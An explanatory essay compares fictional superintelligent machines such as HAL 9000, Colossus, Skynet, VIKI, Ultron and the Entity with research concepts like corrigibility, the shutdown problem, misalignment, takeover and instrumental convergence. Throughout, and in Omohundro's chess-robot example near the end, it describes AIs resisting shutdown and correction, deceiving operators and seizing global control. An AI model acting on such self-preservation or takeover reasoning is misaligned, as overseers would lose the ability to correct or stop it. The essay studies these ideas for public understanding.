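# Superintelligent AI in fiction: the single-minded machine and its effect on public ideas of AI risk

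## What does it mean for an AI to be goal-directed?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but films and novels have portrayed such machines for decades, often as pursuing a single goal quickly, without limit and on a global scale. Skynet, the military computer that turns on humanity in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a familiar example. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI also discuss machines with a single overriding goal, but they disagree about whether real systems are likely to have one. Comparing the fictional machines with real ones requires a few terms, most of them about goals.

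The best chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, classes them as narrow AI. A superintelligence would far exceed humans in law, medicine, engineering and negotiation at once, as these programs do in chess. The report describes even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, as hypothetical.

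### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Computer scientists disagree about which systems qualify, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. A 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A thermostat does not meet a 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues, which requires a system's actions to keep contributing to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

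Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about particular outcomes. A commuter who takes another street when the road is closed is much more goal-directed than a tram that stops at the barrier.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a practical test for goals: we may treat a system as having them when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (2018) works through three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain the curve of its fall, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A program that plays the board game Go is better described as having a goal, because a mechanical account would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary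 numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts the moves well.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. The analyst picks a candidate goal and writes it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. The analyst then models how a system optimising that score should behave and measures how well the model predicts what the system under study does. The better the prediction, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that goal.

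Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, questions this approach in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He objects that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, and that Dennett's test works only for an observer who already has a fair idea which goals are likely. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal workings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence. It tests how an agent's behaviour holds up when its environment changes, and also probes the agent's internal representations. A single agreed numerical measure seems a long way off, but rough comparisons are easier to defend and are mostly what a discussion of fiction needs.

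Ngo proposes looking at what a system does when it "thinks". He describes a fully goal-directed system as one that understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, chooses between them by their outcomes, takes distant and long-term effects into account, works as a unit to carry out the chosen plan, and changes it when circumstances change. Each trait is a matter of degree. A calculator probably has none of them, a GPS navigator that reroutes drivers around congestion has a little of some, and most animals have several in part.

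He also distinguishes a system's goals from the purpose it was designed for. Insects sustain complex societies without understanding what a society is, because evolution gave them the right instincts. Similarly, an AI could be very good at the task its designers chose without having that task as its own goal.

### Four dimensions

Four features of a goal-directed system matter most for comparing real machines with fictional ones: how many goals it has, how far those goals extend, whether they can ever be fully met, and whether the system accepts correction.

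People care about many things at once. An employee who has to finish a report by Friday also wants to keep her colleagues' respect, stay within the law and see her children, and each of these limits what she will do to finish it. A thermostat, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, "carries a setpoint and little else". Engineers can also give a machine several objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a drone that must search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Only final goals count here, meaning those that a system pursues for their own sake. A system pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal, as earning money may for the employee and taking the opponent's queen does for a chess program. A machine with a single final goal can therefore have elaborate plans with many instrumental goals.

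A system can plan far ahead within a narrow domain and ignore everything outside it. A chess program's plans consist only of legal chess moves. If someone tips over the board, it does nothing, because the physical board plays no part in its calculations. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that such a program searches only the space its makers defined. It is responding to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whom it reads as warning that even a simple chess algorithm might pursue victory by any means. *Chess bots do not have goals* adds that many different goals would produce identical play on the board, that very few of them would look like trying to win in the real world, and that nothing in the training favours those few. This holds for chess, but a reply on the same page points out that nobody expects to train a general AI in so narrow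 a domain. The human example suggests that an AI's goals may also extend beyond what its training selected for. As Ngo notes, evolution never selected for caring about the far side of the world or about future centuries, yet some people devote their lives to both.

A maximiser always prefers more of what it values, while a satisficer stops once an outcome is good enough. Someone who rents the first flat that is dry, affordable and near work is satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon studied satisficers, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes his designs as deliberating until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that all real agents, human or artificial, have to satisfice because they lack the information, computing power and time to examine every possibility. Those limits keep any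 agent from finding the perfect answer, but an agent subject to them could still always prefer more of what it values.

Engineers can build a stopping point into the goal itself. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies rewards modelled on hunger, where an artificial agent earns reward by reducing a "drive". If D₀ is the strength of the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values, the reward at step t is Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

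(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ

The agent can never gain more relief than it lacked at the start, so it gains nothing by going to extremes to increase its total. However, the experiments found wireheading on several tasks, meaning that agents obtained the satisfaction signal without doing the work it was supposed to reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses another way of "optimizing less hard", called quantilisation, in which the system picks at random from a set of good-enough actions. If very few of those actions are harmful, a random pick is very likely safe, but someone first has to supply a set that can be trusted.

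Even a modest goal can lead to extreme effort. A traveller who wants only to catch one flight could camp at the airport for a week, because each extra day makes missing it slightly less likely, though people rarely behave like this.

An AI that accepts correction is called corrigible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses a definition from Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible system cooperates when its creators intervene to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. The human parallel is a person who changes their behaviour in response to criticism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents a narrower definition from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. The paper drops the ban on causing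 a shutdown, since an agent that is about to do catastrophic damage perhaps ought to encourage one. It also limits the requirement to particular circumstances, just as a good employee stops work when her manager tells her to but might not stop for a stranger.

| | What it cares about | Reach | Stopping point | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One thing: temperature | One room or building | Stops at the setting | Cannot resist |
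| Chess program | One thing: the result of the game | Legal moves in one game | Maximises its chance of winning until the game ends | Cannot resist; the user can close it at any time |
| Human employee | Many things, inside and outside work | Mostly the job, sometimes well beyond it | Usually settles for good enough | Usually accepts it, sometimes argues or resigns |
| Skynet | One thing: its own survival | The whole world | None; it still hunts survivors decades after the war | Attacks when its operators try to switch it off |

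The extreme case is the combination in the bottom row: one goal, world-scale reach, no stopping point and resistance to correction. Any of these features can be harmless alone. The chess program has one goal and maximises, but people don't fear it. A campaign to eradicate a disease has worldwide reach and isn't finished at ninety per cent, but its staff also care about other things and answer to governments that can end the programme. The dimensions also influence one another, since a system whose goal extends far into the future loses more by a shutdown than one whose goal ends with the game. Some theorists also argue that great capability by itself pushes a system towards maximising. But the content of the goal still matters. Ngo points out that a highly goal-directed AI might never seek power if its goal was to remain subordinate to humans.

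### Speed

Stories often add a fifth assumption, that everything happens fast. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet becomes self-aware less than a month after going online, and nuclear war follows at once. None of the four dimensions requires speed, so a maximiser could spend a century on its plans. Speed doesn't imply goals either, since a calculator is fast and has none.

Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Teachers, colleagues and rivals would have time to notice and adjust if a pupil of ordinary ability took thirty years to become the best mathematician, surgeon and lawyer alive, but not if it took a weekend. The speed at which a machine acquires its abilities also differs from the speed at which it uses them, although films tend to treat the two as the same.

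### Misalignment and takeover

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. People can produce a similar mismatch without computers. For example, a call centre that rewards staff for short calls may find them hanging up on customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would call this goal misspecification, because the stated objective was an imperfect stand-in for the real one. It distinguishes this from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but applies it wrongly in new situations. Similarly, a child who has learned to greet everyone at family parties might also greet an intruder.

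An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, and no longer humans, hold decisive control over the world. A small-scale equivalent is a family firm whose hired manager gradually gains so much control over its accounts, contracts and staff that the owners can no longer dismiss him. Humans could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption would cause this, even if no machine gained control. The international review also describes passive loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions that their own control wears away.

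### Intelligence, consciousness and hostility

In the Terminator films, Skynet becomes intelligent, conscious and hostile at essentially the same time, but in reality these are three separate properties. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and carry out intellectual tasks. Consciousness means having experiences, so that being the system feels like something. Hostility is a wish to do harm. For example, a mouse presumably feels pain but cannot do algebra, and a toddler having a tantrum is conscious and briefly hostile but has very little ability to plan.

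Intelligence does not have to come with goals. Ngo argues that goal-directedness is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and he can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer while having none of his six traits. He compares them to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful processing but has hardly any aims. He also sees reasons why AI might become goal-directed. Training in open-ended environments rewards systems that plan ahead, and developers have commercial reasons to prefer more goal-directed products because they are more useful.

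Goals do not require consciousness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say explicitly that their account of AI agents does not depend on humanlike mental states, since a robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without having beliefs about the room that resemble ours. It is easy to conflate goals with consciousness in argument. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a Computational Complexity blog post responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a "crafty sentient AI hellbent on destroying humanity" could succeed, and then questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. By the blog's own summary, however, the book claims only that one can treat AI as though it had desires, a claim that does not involve sentience or hatred of humanity.

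Fear of death is a similar case. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), pleads with the astronaut who is disconnecting it. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that the human instinct for self-preservation comes from natural selection, so there is no reason to expect it in machines with a different origin. This is a fair objection to HAL's terror but a weaker one to its resistance, because even a system without fear could have a reason to stay switched on if it needed to finish a task.

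## How do films and novels portray a very powerful AI?

HAL and Skynet both kill people who try to switch them off, but HAL's aim is to complete a voyage, while Skynet's is to exterminate humanity. Four other well-known machines differ from both: Colossus, a defence computer in a 1966 novel and a 1970 film; VIKI, which controls an army of household robots in *I, Robot* (2004); Ultron, the villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015); and the Entity, a rogue program in the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025. Some of these six fit the description of a machine with one goal and no limits much better than others, though it is easy to remember them all that way.

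### HAL and the mission

HAL runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its way to Jupiter. The mission's planners have told HAL, but not the astronauts, that the real purpose of the voyage is to follow up a signal that an alien object on the Moon sent towards the planet. HAL reports a fault in part of the ship's antenna, but Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts who are awake, find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod where HAL cannot hear them to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole during a spacewalk, cuts off the life support of the three hibernating astronauts and refuses to let Bowman back on board, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

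HAL is ruthless, but only aboard one ship, and it shows no interest in Earth. Its task would end once the expedition finished its work at Jupiter. It would also hardly count as a superintelligence, since it talks and plays chess very well but shows no sign of far exceeding the best humans at most things.

HAL may not have a single goal. The film never explains HAL's mistake about the antenna, but Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with the director Stanley Kubrick, explains it in his novel of the same name. HAL has orders to give the crew accurate information and also to deceive them about the mission, and this conflict causes its errors. HAL then kills crew members because it faces disconnection. Someone who has seen only the film can reasonably conclude instead that HAL values its mission above human life.

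### Colossus and VIKI

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* and Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear weapons, expecting a logical, unemotional machine to make the world safer. Its designer, Charles Forbin, makes sure nobody can tamper with it. In the film, it sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat.

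Colossus's first message announces that "there is another system", a Soviet defence computer called Guardian. The two machines ask for a link and soon exchange mathematics that no human can follow. When the governments nervously cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and the governments quickly restore the connection. The machines then order the killing of Guardian's creator, whom they no longer need, and put Forbin under constant surveillance. Colossus later addresses the world as "The Voice of World Control" and offers humanity a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied dead".

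In one sense Colossus does what its makers asked. They wanted it to prevent war, and it concludes that the surest way is to rule everyone who might start one. This is a good fictional example of goal misspecification, because the government presumably also wanted to stay in charge, and "no war" was only a stand-in for what it wanted. Most of Colossus's cruelty is a means to its goal. When programmers try to overload it, it has them shot. When the two governments secretly disarm its missiles, it detonates two of them and kills thousands to teach people not to interfere. It also plans to move all 500,000 inhabitants of Crete off the island to make room for a larger computer.

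Colossus doesn't hate anyone. It promises an age of progress and tells Forbin that he will come to love it. In the film Forbin answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is a doubtful "Never?"

The machine resisted correction because its makers wanted a deterrent that no enemy could disable, and they built one that they could not disable either.

VIKI also extends an assigned duty to all humanity. It is the central computer of U.S. Robotics, a company whose robots work in homes across Chicago in 2035, and it follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break the first two. VIKI observes that people fight wars and poison their environment. It concludes that keeping humanity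 safe requires taking away people's freedom and sacrificing some of them, and it sends the company's newest robots to force everyone indoors.

VIKI takes the important step when it widens the First Law from protecting "a human being" to protecting "humanity". An order to stop then becomes a threat to humanity, and because a robot only has to obey orders that are compatible with the First Law, the Laws require VIKI to ignore it. Asimov had made the same change in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where the machines that manage the world economy put humanity's welfare above that of individuals. Those machines act quietly, though, by arranging for a few of their opponents to lose influential jobs. Kanta Dihal, who studies AI in fiction, calls the Laws "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. Asimov's plots do generally depend on the Laws producing results that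 nobody expected.

Sonny, another robot in *I, Robot*, was given the ability to disregard the Laws by his maker. He understands VIKI's plan but won't help because it seems too heartless to him. The contrast suggests that VIKI's reasoning is dangerous partly because it considers only one concern.

### Skynet, Ultron and the Entity

The American military puts Skynet in charge of its defences, and Skynet decides on its own to destroy humanity when it becomes self-aware. The first two films explain this decision differently. In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that the computer came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator says that Skynet's operators panicked and tried to shut it down when it became self-aware. Skynet then fired its missiles at Russia, knowing that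 the Russian response would kill its enemies at home.

Reese describes Skynet's attack as a pre-emptive strike on the whole species, while the Terminator describes it as self-defence that goes far beyond the people who provoked it. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, summarises Skynet as a system that gains self-awareness and perceives humans as a threat, which is closer to Reese's account. Skynet has no lines in either film and both accounts come from other characters, so the audience knows much more about what it does than why.

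Ultron, by contrast, talks constantly. Tony Stark and Bruce Banner, two members of a superhero team called the Avengers, create it to defend the Earth so that the world will no longer need the team. Almost as soon as it wakes, Ultron decides that the Avengers are an obstacle to peace, and later that all humans are. It plans to wipe out humanity and leave only machines by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it.

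In this story of a duty taken too far, Ultron's feelings are at least as important as its reasoning. It sneers at people, makes jokes and flies into a rage when an arms dealer compares it to Stark. It behaves like a clever, resentful son who wants to outdo his father and be rid of him. Baker quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that anthropomorphising superintelligence is "a most fecund source of misconceptions". Ultron is the clearest example of this anthropomorphism among the six, because its contempt for humanity is a human emotion that its assigned task does not explain.

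The Entity's motives are the least explained. It begins as an American cyberweapon, becomes self-aware and spreads through the world's computer networks. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) it takes over the nuclear powers' arsenals one by one, with help from a cult whose members have infiltrated governments and armed forces. It also demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa, where it could survive the war it is about to start. Fictional AIs often want to survive, but it is unclear why this one wants a war. A program that cared only about survival would have little to gain from destroying the power stations and networks it runs on.

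People also make the Entity harder to stop. Several governments would rather own it than destroy it, and the director of the CIA is still trying to capture it shortly before the final launch. The hero's team tricks it into entering a portable drive instead of the bunker.

### How the six differ

| | Goal | Who gave it | Reach | Motive | Accepts correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000 | Completing the mission to Jupiter | Mission planners | One spaceship | Obedience to orders that may conflict, then self-defence | No; it kills crew members to avoid disconnection |
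| Colossus | Preventing war | The US government; Colossus widens it | The whole world | Obedience taken too far | No; it punishes sabotage with executions and missiles |
| Skynet | Exterminating humanity | Nobody; it forms the aim on becoming self-aware | The whole world | Self-defence | No; in the 1991 film an attempted shutdown starts the war |
| VIKI | Protecting humanity | U.S. Robotics, through the Three Laws; VIKI widens it | All humanity | Obedience taken too far | No; it treats orders to stop as a danger to humanity |
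| Ultron | First peace, later human extinction | Stark and Banner chose peace; Ultron chose extinction | The whole world | Contempt, and resentment of its maker | No; it attacks its makers within minutes |
| The Entity | Surviving and controlling the world's nuclear weapons | Nobody; it began as a cyberweapon | The whole world | Apparently self-defence, with little explanation | No; it tries to eliminate anyone who could destroy it |

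The last column is the only one in which all six agree, because a machine that shut down when asked would end the plot early. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report based on workshops about AI in fiction and journalism, observes that storytelling favours conflict and that stories set in a perfect world tend to be dull because nothing goes wrong in them. Writers therefore have good reasons to make a machine resist, whatever they think real machines would do.

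The six differ much more in where their goals come from. Colossus and VIKI follow an instruction but apply it more widely than anyone intended. Their stories warn against giving a powerful machine a badly chosen instruction, and both would still be frightening if the machine had no feelings. Skynet's story depends on self-awareness, which leads it to an aim that no human gave it. Viewers might therefore conclude that an AI becomes dangerous when it "wakes up" if they knew only the Terminator films, or when people specify its goal if they knew only Colossus.

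None of the six is strictly a maximiser like the one in a well-known thought experiment, which would go on making paperclips for as long as it could find material. HAL has a task that ends. Ultron wants a particular catastrophe, after which its work would be largely done. Skynet comes closer, because it would keep killing while anyone survived, though its war would presumably end with the last human being. Preventing war and protecting humanity are goals that can never be finished. A war could always break out next year, so Colossus has a permanent reason to stay in power, but even Colossus isn't trying to produce more and more peace.

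Humans or their allies defeat HAL, VIKI, Ultron and the Entity. Skynet is losing its war when it sends its first assassin back in time. Only Colossus is still firmly in control at the end of its story, although the novel has two sequels.

Several of these machines also lack the human form that AI is commonly said to take in fiction. The Royal Society report describes a strong tendency towards humanoid machines, and the Royal Society's *AI narratives* describes the typical public idea of AI as "an embodied, super-human intelligence". Ultron fits this description, but HAL is a voice and a red lens, Colossus is a complex of computers inside a mountain, and the Entity is software. The report notes that visual storytelling needs bodies, and most of these machines act through agents that have them. Skynet builds Terminators that can pass for people, VIKI commands humanoid robots, and the Entity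 works through a human assassin called Gabriel. Much of what audiences see is these agents, which may be why the figure people remember from the Terminator films is a muscular robot and not the defence computer that sent it.

### Powerful machines with other aims

Ava, the humanoid robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), is as manipulative as any of the six, but she does not want to take over the world. Nathan, the technology billionaire who built her, keeps her locked in his remote house and invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she is conscious. Ava persuades Caleb that she cares for him, uses him to escape, stabs Nathan and leaves Caleb trapped inside. She had earlier told Caleb that if she ever got out, she would like to watch people at a busy traffic junction, and in the last scene she does something very similar.

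Ava's aim is to escape, which is modest and can be fully met. Nathan encouraged that aim, because his real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out. He intended to replace her with a later model afterwards. Her resistance to correction is therefore much easier to sympathise with than Skynet's, even though she leaves Caleb to die after he helps her.

Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), is probably more capable than Ava. She reads a book in an instant, helps her owner Theodore with his work and falls in love with him. Later she admits that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other operating systems develop interests that humans cannot share, and eventually they all leave. Nobody tries to shut them down and they don't harm anyone. Samantha has many goals, which change as she learns, and she doesn't seek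 to control people.

Some novels portray powerful AIs that benefit whole societies. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), published the same year as *Colossus*, a computer that has become conscious helps a lunar colony win its independence, largely because it enjoys the rebels' company. The Royal Society report identifies Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as fiction's most sustained picture of benevolent AI government. The Minds, which run the Culture's ships and habitats, are far more intelligent than its human citizens and hold most of the real power. They have nearly all the traits that make Colossus frightening, but they lack its intolerance and let the citizens live very much as they please.

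### How typical are these machines?

Six characters chosen for their fame cannot show what is common in fiction as a whole. Several studies cover much larger collections of stories, but they address other questions.

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorts its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

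| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives us much longer lives | Inhumanity: we lose our identity in the process |
| Ease: AI frees us from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs us any more |
| Gratification: AI fulfils our desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives us power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Control connects the two columns. An army of robots satisfies the hope for dominance while it obeys, but realises the fear of an uprising once it is out of control. Colossus moves from one to the other soon after its makers switch it on, and Skynet follows the same course. *Her* fits much better under gratification and alienation, since Theodore finds the ideal companion and drifts away from other people, at least for a while. In *WALL·E* (2008), ease turns into obsolescence, as machines do everything for the spaceship's passengers,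 who have almost forgotten how to walk.

The machine that seizes power belongs to one of the survey's eight categories. The categories classify themes without measuring how often each occurs, so they don't show what share of stories feature such a machine. The survey also mixes novels and films with non-fiction, including predictions by technologists.

The Royal Society report relies mainly on expert judgement. The society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, brought together more than 150 specialists at four workshops in 2017 and 2018. The report concludes that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. It traces stories of rebellion to *Frankenstein* (1818) and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots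 destroying their masters. Evidence at the workshops included a quantitative analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI. This agrees with Cave and Dihal, but both researchers also worked on the report, so the two projects were not fully independent.

The report also suggests that the same kind of machine keeps returning because films are expensive and studios prefer ideas that have already made money. It quotes Lana Wachowski, one of the directors of *The Matrix*, complaining that studios approve films based on past films. A successful film about a killer machine is therefore likely to lead to more of them, even if writers and audiences would have welcomed something else.

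Two computer-assisted studies give a better idea of how common different kinds of fictional AI are. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Wright, 2022) summarises work by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, who identified four types. The most common is "human-type" AI, which looks like a person, speaks fluently, learns from its surroundings and has an independent role in society. "Infrastructure-type" AI looks nothing like a person, is highly connected and manages facilities. "Buddy-type" AI helps people with their tasks, and "machine-type" AI is automated and generally does not learn. Ava fits the human type, whereas HAL and VIKI are closer to the infrastructure type. So the computer that runs everything is probably not the most common AI in science fiction, though it may be the most common in discussions of AI takeover.

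For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), Peiro, Loup and Aroles selected 113 films from the Internet Movie Database and ran 565 pages of their synopses through software that groups passages by vocabulary. The software classified 73% of the text. The largest group, with 27% of the classified passages, contained words such as "gun", "shoot", "truck" and "run". The researchers named it "antagonist", and its passages come mainly from the Terminator films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. Another group, which they named "support", made up 22% and came mostly from *Star Wars*.

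The percentages measure passages of text, so a long synopsis full of chases counts for more than a short one, and the 27% figure does not mean that AI is the enemy in 27% of films. The software also had no information about motives. It put *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in a group called "institution", alongside *2001*, because that group's vocabulary includes "computer", "Soviet", "president" and "government". A computer that conquers the world by threatening presidents is therefore in a different group from a robot that chases people in a truck, though both are plainly antagonists.

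### The 169-film corpus

Andrew Maynard, a researcher who writes about technology and society, classified 169 films about AI in Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (2026). The films date from 1927 to 2026 and cover 31 countries and 21 languages. He assigned each film to one of eight kinds of future and coded 32% as dystopian. Another 22% were "continuation", in which the world stays much as it is but with AI in it, and 12% were "protopia", a future of gradual improvement. The dystopian share has declined over the century, and films about the benefits of AI have become slightly more common.

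The figure of 32% is lower than many people would expect, partly because Maynard defines a dystopia as a worse world in which human beings are still the main characters. He puts films in which AI defeats or displaces humanity in a separate category, "supersession", the closest of the eight to an AI takeover. The text of his essay gives no percentage for supersession, but it can't be larger than 22%, because continuation is the second-largest category. Dystopia and supersession together therefore make up between 32% and 54% of the films. At the lower end, most films about AI have fairly hopeful or open futures, but at the upper end, slightly more than half are bleak.

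The corpus has other limits, several of which Maynard acknowledges. He compiled and coded it with Claude Code, an AI assistant he calls "not-always-reliable", although he supervised each step and published the full database for others to check. The corpus has not been peer reviewed, and he says it does not yet meet the standard of a publishable study. The categories are subjective, so another person might code the same films differently.

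More importantly, the categories describe the future in the film, not the machine's goal. *The Final Reckoning* ends with the Entity in a drive and the world still standing, so a coder could fairly label it "continuation", though the film is about an AI that nearly kills everyone. The same is true of any story in which the heroes stop a takeover in time, as they do in most such stories. Maynard did record separately whether each film presents AI mainly as a risk, as a benefit, neutrally or in a complex way, and he notes that some films combine a risky AI with a continuing world. But "risk" would cover HAL, Skynet and Ava alike, and would not distinguish a machine that wants to rule the planet from one that wants to leave a house.

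Finally, the corpus counts every film once, however many people saw it. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* took about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked in 1970, while *The Final Reckoning* took nearly $600 million worldwide. Inflation and incomplete records explain only a small part of that difference. Maynard says a Hollywood blockbuster probably has far more influence than a small independent film, but he leaves the weighting to future work. The films an ordinary cinemagoer sees could be much more dystopian than the corpus if frightening films are the popular ones, or much less so if audiences prefer friendly robots.

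### Western and Japanese stories

Maynard compared five countries or regions and found that American films were the least likely to be dystopian. Films from the United Kingdom and Japan were darker. This seems to contradict the Royal Society report, which contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with friendlier ones in Japan. According to the report, the Terminator is the most common representation of intelligent machines in the UK, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a plump blue robot cat. The report also mentions Mighty Atom (Astro Boy in English), the friendly hero of a manga series that began in 1952. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the report, made this contrast one of its main points.

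The two findings may be compatible. Maynard counted only films, whereas Doraemon and Mighty Atom began in comics and also became famous through television. The Royal Society was describing which character represents AI in the public mind, and a much-loved robot cat can fill that role even in a country with many gloomy films about AI. The report offers this contrast as an example of what future research on other cultures might examine, and does not support it with a count.

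The two sources also measure different things, since the report covers the machine's role as a friend, tool, servant or enemy, and Maynard's category covers the state of the world. A grim world doesn't determine the machine's role. The Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) is set in a grim city of cyborgs and government conspiracies, but its AI shows no interest in ruling anyone. The AI, a program that an intelligence agency created for espionage, asks for political asylum and wants to merge with the heroine.

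The choice of films could also matter. Japanese films that are well known abroad may not represent Japanese films about AI as a whole, and a corpus built largely from English-language sources would probably favour them. The disagreement is also smaller for Britain than for the United States, since the Royal Society concentrated on the UK and Maynard too found British films more dystopian than American ones. The present evidence is too weak to say whether Japan or the West tells darker stories about AI.

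### What nobody has counted

None of these studies records what the machine is trying to achieve. A search found no content analysis that classifies fictional AIs by goal or motive, although one may exist. Without such a study, the claim that popular fiction usually gives a powerful AI one unlimited goal rests on well-known examples, and even these vary more than the claim suggests.

A useful study of these examples would have to record each machine's goal at the beginning and at the end, because Ultron's changes completely and Colossus's grows. Coders would also have to separate final goals from instrumental ones. Otherwise every machine that seizes nuclear weapons would appear to have the same goal, though Colossus uses them to keep the peace and Skynet to exterminate its enemies. Coders should also note whether the audience learns the goal from the machine or from another character, as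 with Skynet. Even with careful rules, two coders could disagree about HAL if only one of them had read Clarke's novel.

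## Would a very capable AI pursue one goal without limit?

The best-known machine with a single unlimited goal comes from a philosophy paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Its programmers meant well but made a serious mistake in designing its goals.

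In Bostrom's example, now known as the paperclip maximiser, a machine wants as many paperclips as possible. He assumed this goal, so the example can't show that a real AI would want anything similar. In the same paper, he sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. The case for taking the paperclip maximiser seriously depends on the further claims that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and stay switched on, and that great intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals.

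### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. He describes several "drives", tendencies that he says will be present in advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. In a conference talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrates them with a chess-playing robot that ends up behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

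The robot scores possible futures by how many chess games it wins in them. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it gives that future a very low score and acts to prevent it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to take other people's computers. It would also win fewer games if its owners changed its goal, so it has a reason to stop them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds that a robot that expects its maker to keep trying to unplug it will look for a permanent way to stop him, because its utility function attaches no penalty to murder.

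Omohundro's robot, unlike an ordinary chess program, has to understand that it needs electricity, that people can cut off the supply, and that it can act to stop them. His argument therefore applies only to agents that understand the wider world and make plans in it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the argument more carefully and calls it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

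Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a machine could resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving its goal, without having any urge to survive.

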